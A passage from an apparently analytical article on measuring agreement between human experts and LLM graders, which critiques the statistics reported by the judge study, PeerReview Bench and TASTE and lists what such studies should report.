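But the shared-bias example shows that a judge can match raters better than they match one another and still be less accurate than any of them. Dorm and Vesterbacka call their result "alignment with a noisy panel, not superiority to it". Before collecting labels, they decided to call a judge adequate only if the experts' alpha reached 0.80 on whether an answer stated a fact and 0.667 on the three-way decision. The experts reached 0.53 and 0.49, so they gave no verdict on either judge. Alpha also varied by subject, from 0.75 for sepsis to 0.20 for immunology, although the immunology figure rests on only 16 decisions.

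Two other results from the same data look better than they are. Sonnet 5 matched the experts' majority on 90% of decisions, but that excludes the 10 decisions, out of 154, that had no majority. Counting those as misses lowers the figure to 84%. Both judges also passed the "alt-test", which leaves out one expert at a time and checks whether the judge agrees with that expert at least as well as the other two do. Dorm and Vesterbacka point out that this test gets easier to pass as the experts disagree more. If the experts answered at random, a judge that also answered at random would match them as well as they matched each other.

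### PeerReview Bench

Kim and colleagues built PeerReview Bench to test new AI reviewers without repeating their expensive study. A language model replaces the scientists in judging whether each criticism is correct, significant and well supported. They tested several models on the 908 criticisms that two scientists had rated.

| Question | Two scientists agree | Claude Opus 4.7 agrees with scientists | Always giving the most common answer |
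|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 85.8% | 87.9% | About 89% |
| How significant is it? | 59.9% | 56.7% | About 55% |
| Is there enough evidence? | 88.0% | 85.6% | About 93% |

A grader that accepted every criticism as correct and well supported would have matched the scientists better than Claude Opus 4.7 did on both questions, as the last column shows. Its figures are estimated from how often the scientists gave each answer. Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the models are at or near the level of human agreement therefore means little. Agreement on "incorrect" alone would be more informative, as it would be for the scientists themselves.

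The benchmark covers 78 papers and gives each AI reviewer two scores. Precision is the share of its criticisms that the grader finds correct, well supported and significant at the highest level. Recall is the share of good human criticisms that the AI reviewer also makes. A human criticism counts as good if both scientists gave it the top rating on all three questions.

Disputed human criticisms therefore don't count toward recall. If one scientist called a criticism significant and the other called it marginally significant, an AI reviewer gets no credit for raising it. Excluding these criticisms makes the list used to measure recall more reliable but shorter, and probably leaves out some serious problems whose importance only one scientist recognized. Most papers in the study had only one set of ratings, so their lists presumably depend on one scientist, and nobody could detect that scientist's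 doubtful choices.

For precision, by contrast, the grader gives one answer for each new criticism, even if two scientists would have disagreed about it. As in the scientists' ratings, much depends on the line between "significant" and "marginally significant".

The grader seems to apply a different standard from the scientists. The scientists gave full marks to 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, 53% of Claude Opus 4.5's and 50% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's. On PeerReview Bench, which uses the grader, the same models have a precision of 89%, 75% and 53%. The order is the same, but GPT-5.2 leads Gemini by 36 points instead of 10. Random errors by the scientists would have narrowed the gap in their ratings, so the true gap may be wider than 10 points. GPT-5.2 may also write in a way that earns higher ratings from the grader than from specialists. Having scientists rate a sample of the criticisms that the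 grader approved would help to settle this.

Recall should also be judged against how often human reviewers make the same criticisms. The highest recall among the twelve models in the main test was 39%, while only about 26% of one human reviewer's criticisms also appear in another's review. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because recall counts only the best human criticisms. Still, a very good reviewer could have low recall by noticing different problems.

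### TASTE

Grading is harder when the question is purely about quality. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. "Which is better?" is also the broadest question people answer about critiques, and the measurement problems are the same there.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 prompts. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each prompt. They then discussed their scores in pairs and could revise them. Baig and colleagues measured agreement between researchers who had not discussed the proposals with each other, so persuasion within a pair could not directly raise the measured agreement.

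| Confidence of the researcher | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues emphasize that agreement rose from 53% to 68%, but that compares all first judgments with only the most confident revised ones. Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Agreement among confident judgments rose by 9 points, but the before and after figures are each based on only 65 to 76 comparisons, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

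The researchers' conversations give some idea of why they disagreed. A language model sorted the disagreements by cause and attributed 17% to one person misreading the proposal and 9% to one person not knowing about earlier work. More careful reading or a literature search could fix those. Another 23% came from different expectations about how a technique would turn out, and 21% from giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. A LessWrong reader commenting on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

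For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about after discussion. They used that researcher's preference as the correct answer. After limiting how often any proposal could appear, they had 92 pairs. One researcher supplied 38 of the answers, so the benchmark partly measures how well a model predicts that person's taste.

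The best of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. The human figure was hard to estimate because most pairs combined proposals for different prompts, and often no second researcher had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore took each proposal's score from a randomly chosen member of the other discussion pair, and counted the higher-scoring proposal as the human choice. The 77% is the accuracy of this method, in which different people may score the two proposals. Agreement was 83% when another researcher had scored both, but that was the case for only 50 of the 92 pairs.

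The human estimate also leaves out seven pairs with tied scores, while the models had to answer all 92. Counting each tie as half right would lower the human estimate to about 75%. The choice of which pairs to remove to enforce the limit on repeated proposals mattered more. When Baig and colleagues simulated removing pairs at random, human agreement ranged from 70% to 82%. The models' scores have a margin of error of about 10 points, so Fable 5 is only narrowly above chance.

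If errors are independent and all researchers are equally accurate, 77% agreement means each is right 87% of the time, and a perfect model would score 87% when graded against their judgments. Fable 5's 60% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 64%. That is 23 points below the researchers, a wider gap than the 17 points between the published figures. This calculation assumes that one proposal is truly better. To the extent that the researchers value different things, the gap measures how much worse the model is at predicting their preferences.

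Part of the gap arose because the models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its prompt, despite the rubric's instruction not to focus on that. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different prompts, where this mattered less.

### What a study should report

Most of the corrections in these sections require only a few numbers that researchers already have. The most useful are the counts of every combination of answers, which also show how well a grader would do by always giving the most common answer. Researchers should still report raw agreement, kappa and AC1 side by side, as Kim and colleagues do, because many readers won't calculate them from the counts.

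Researchers should also report how many people rated each item, how many items each person rated, and whether the raters helped write the rubric. For pairwise preferences, they should give the share of ties and explain how they counted them.

Agreement figures should come from the raters' first answers, before any discussion and before the researchers discard disputed items. Figures from later stages are also worth adding, as Baig and colleagues do, because they show how discussion and discarding items changed agreement. A study that tests a grader should report how closely the grader agrees with individual raters and with their majority, and how closely the raters agree with one another.

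None of these figures would reveal a bias that all the raters share. To look for one, researchers can add test pairs in which neither critique says more than the other, such as a critique and a padded copy of it, and report how often the raters and the automatic grader prefer the padded copy.
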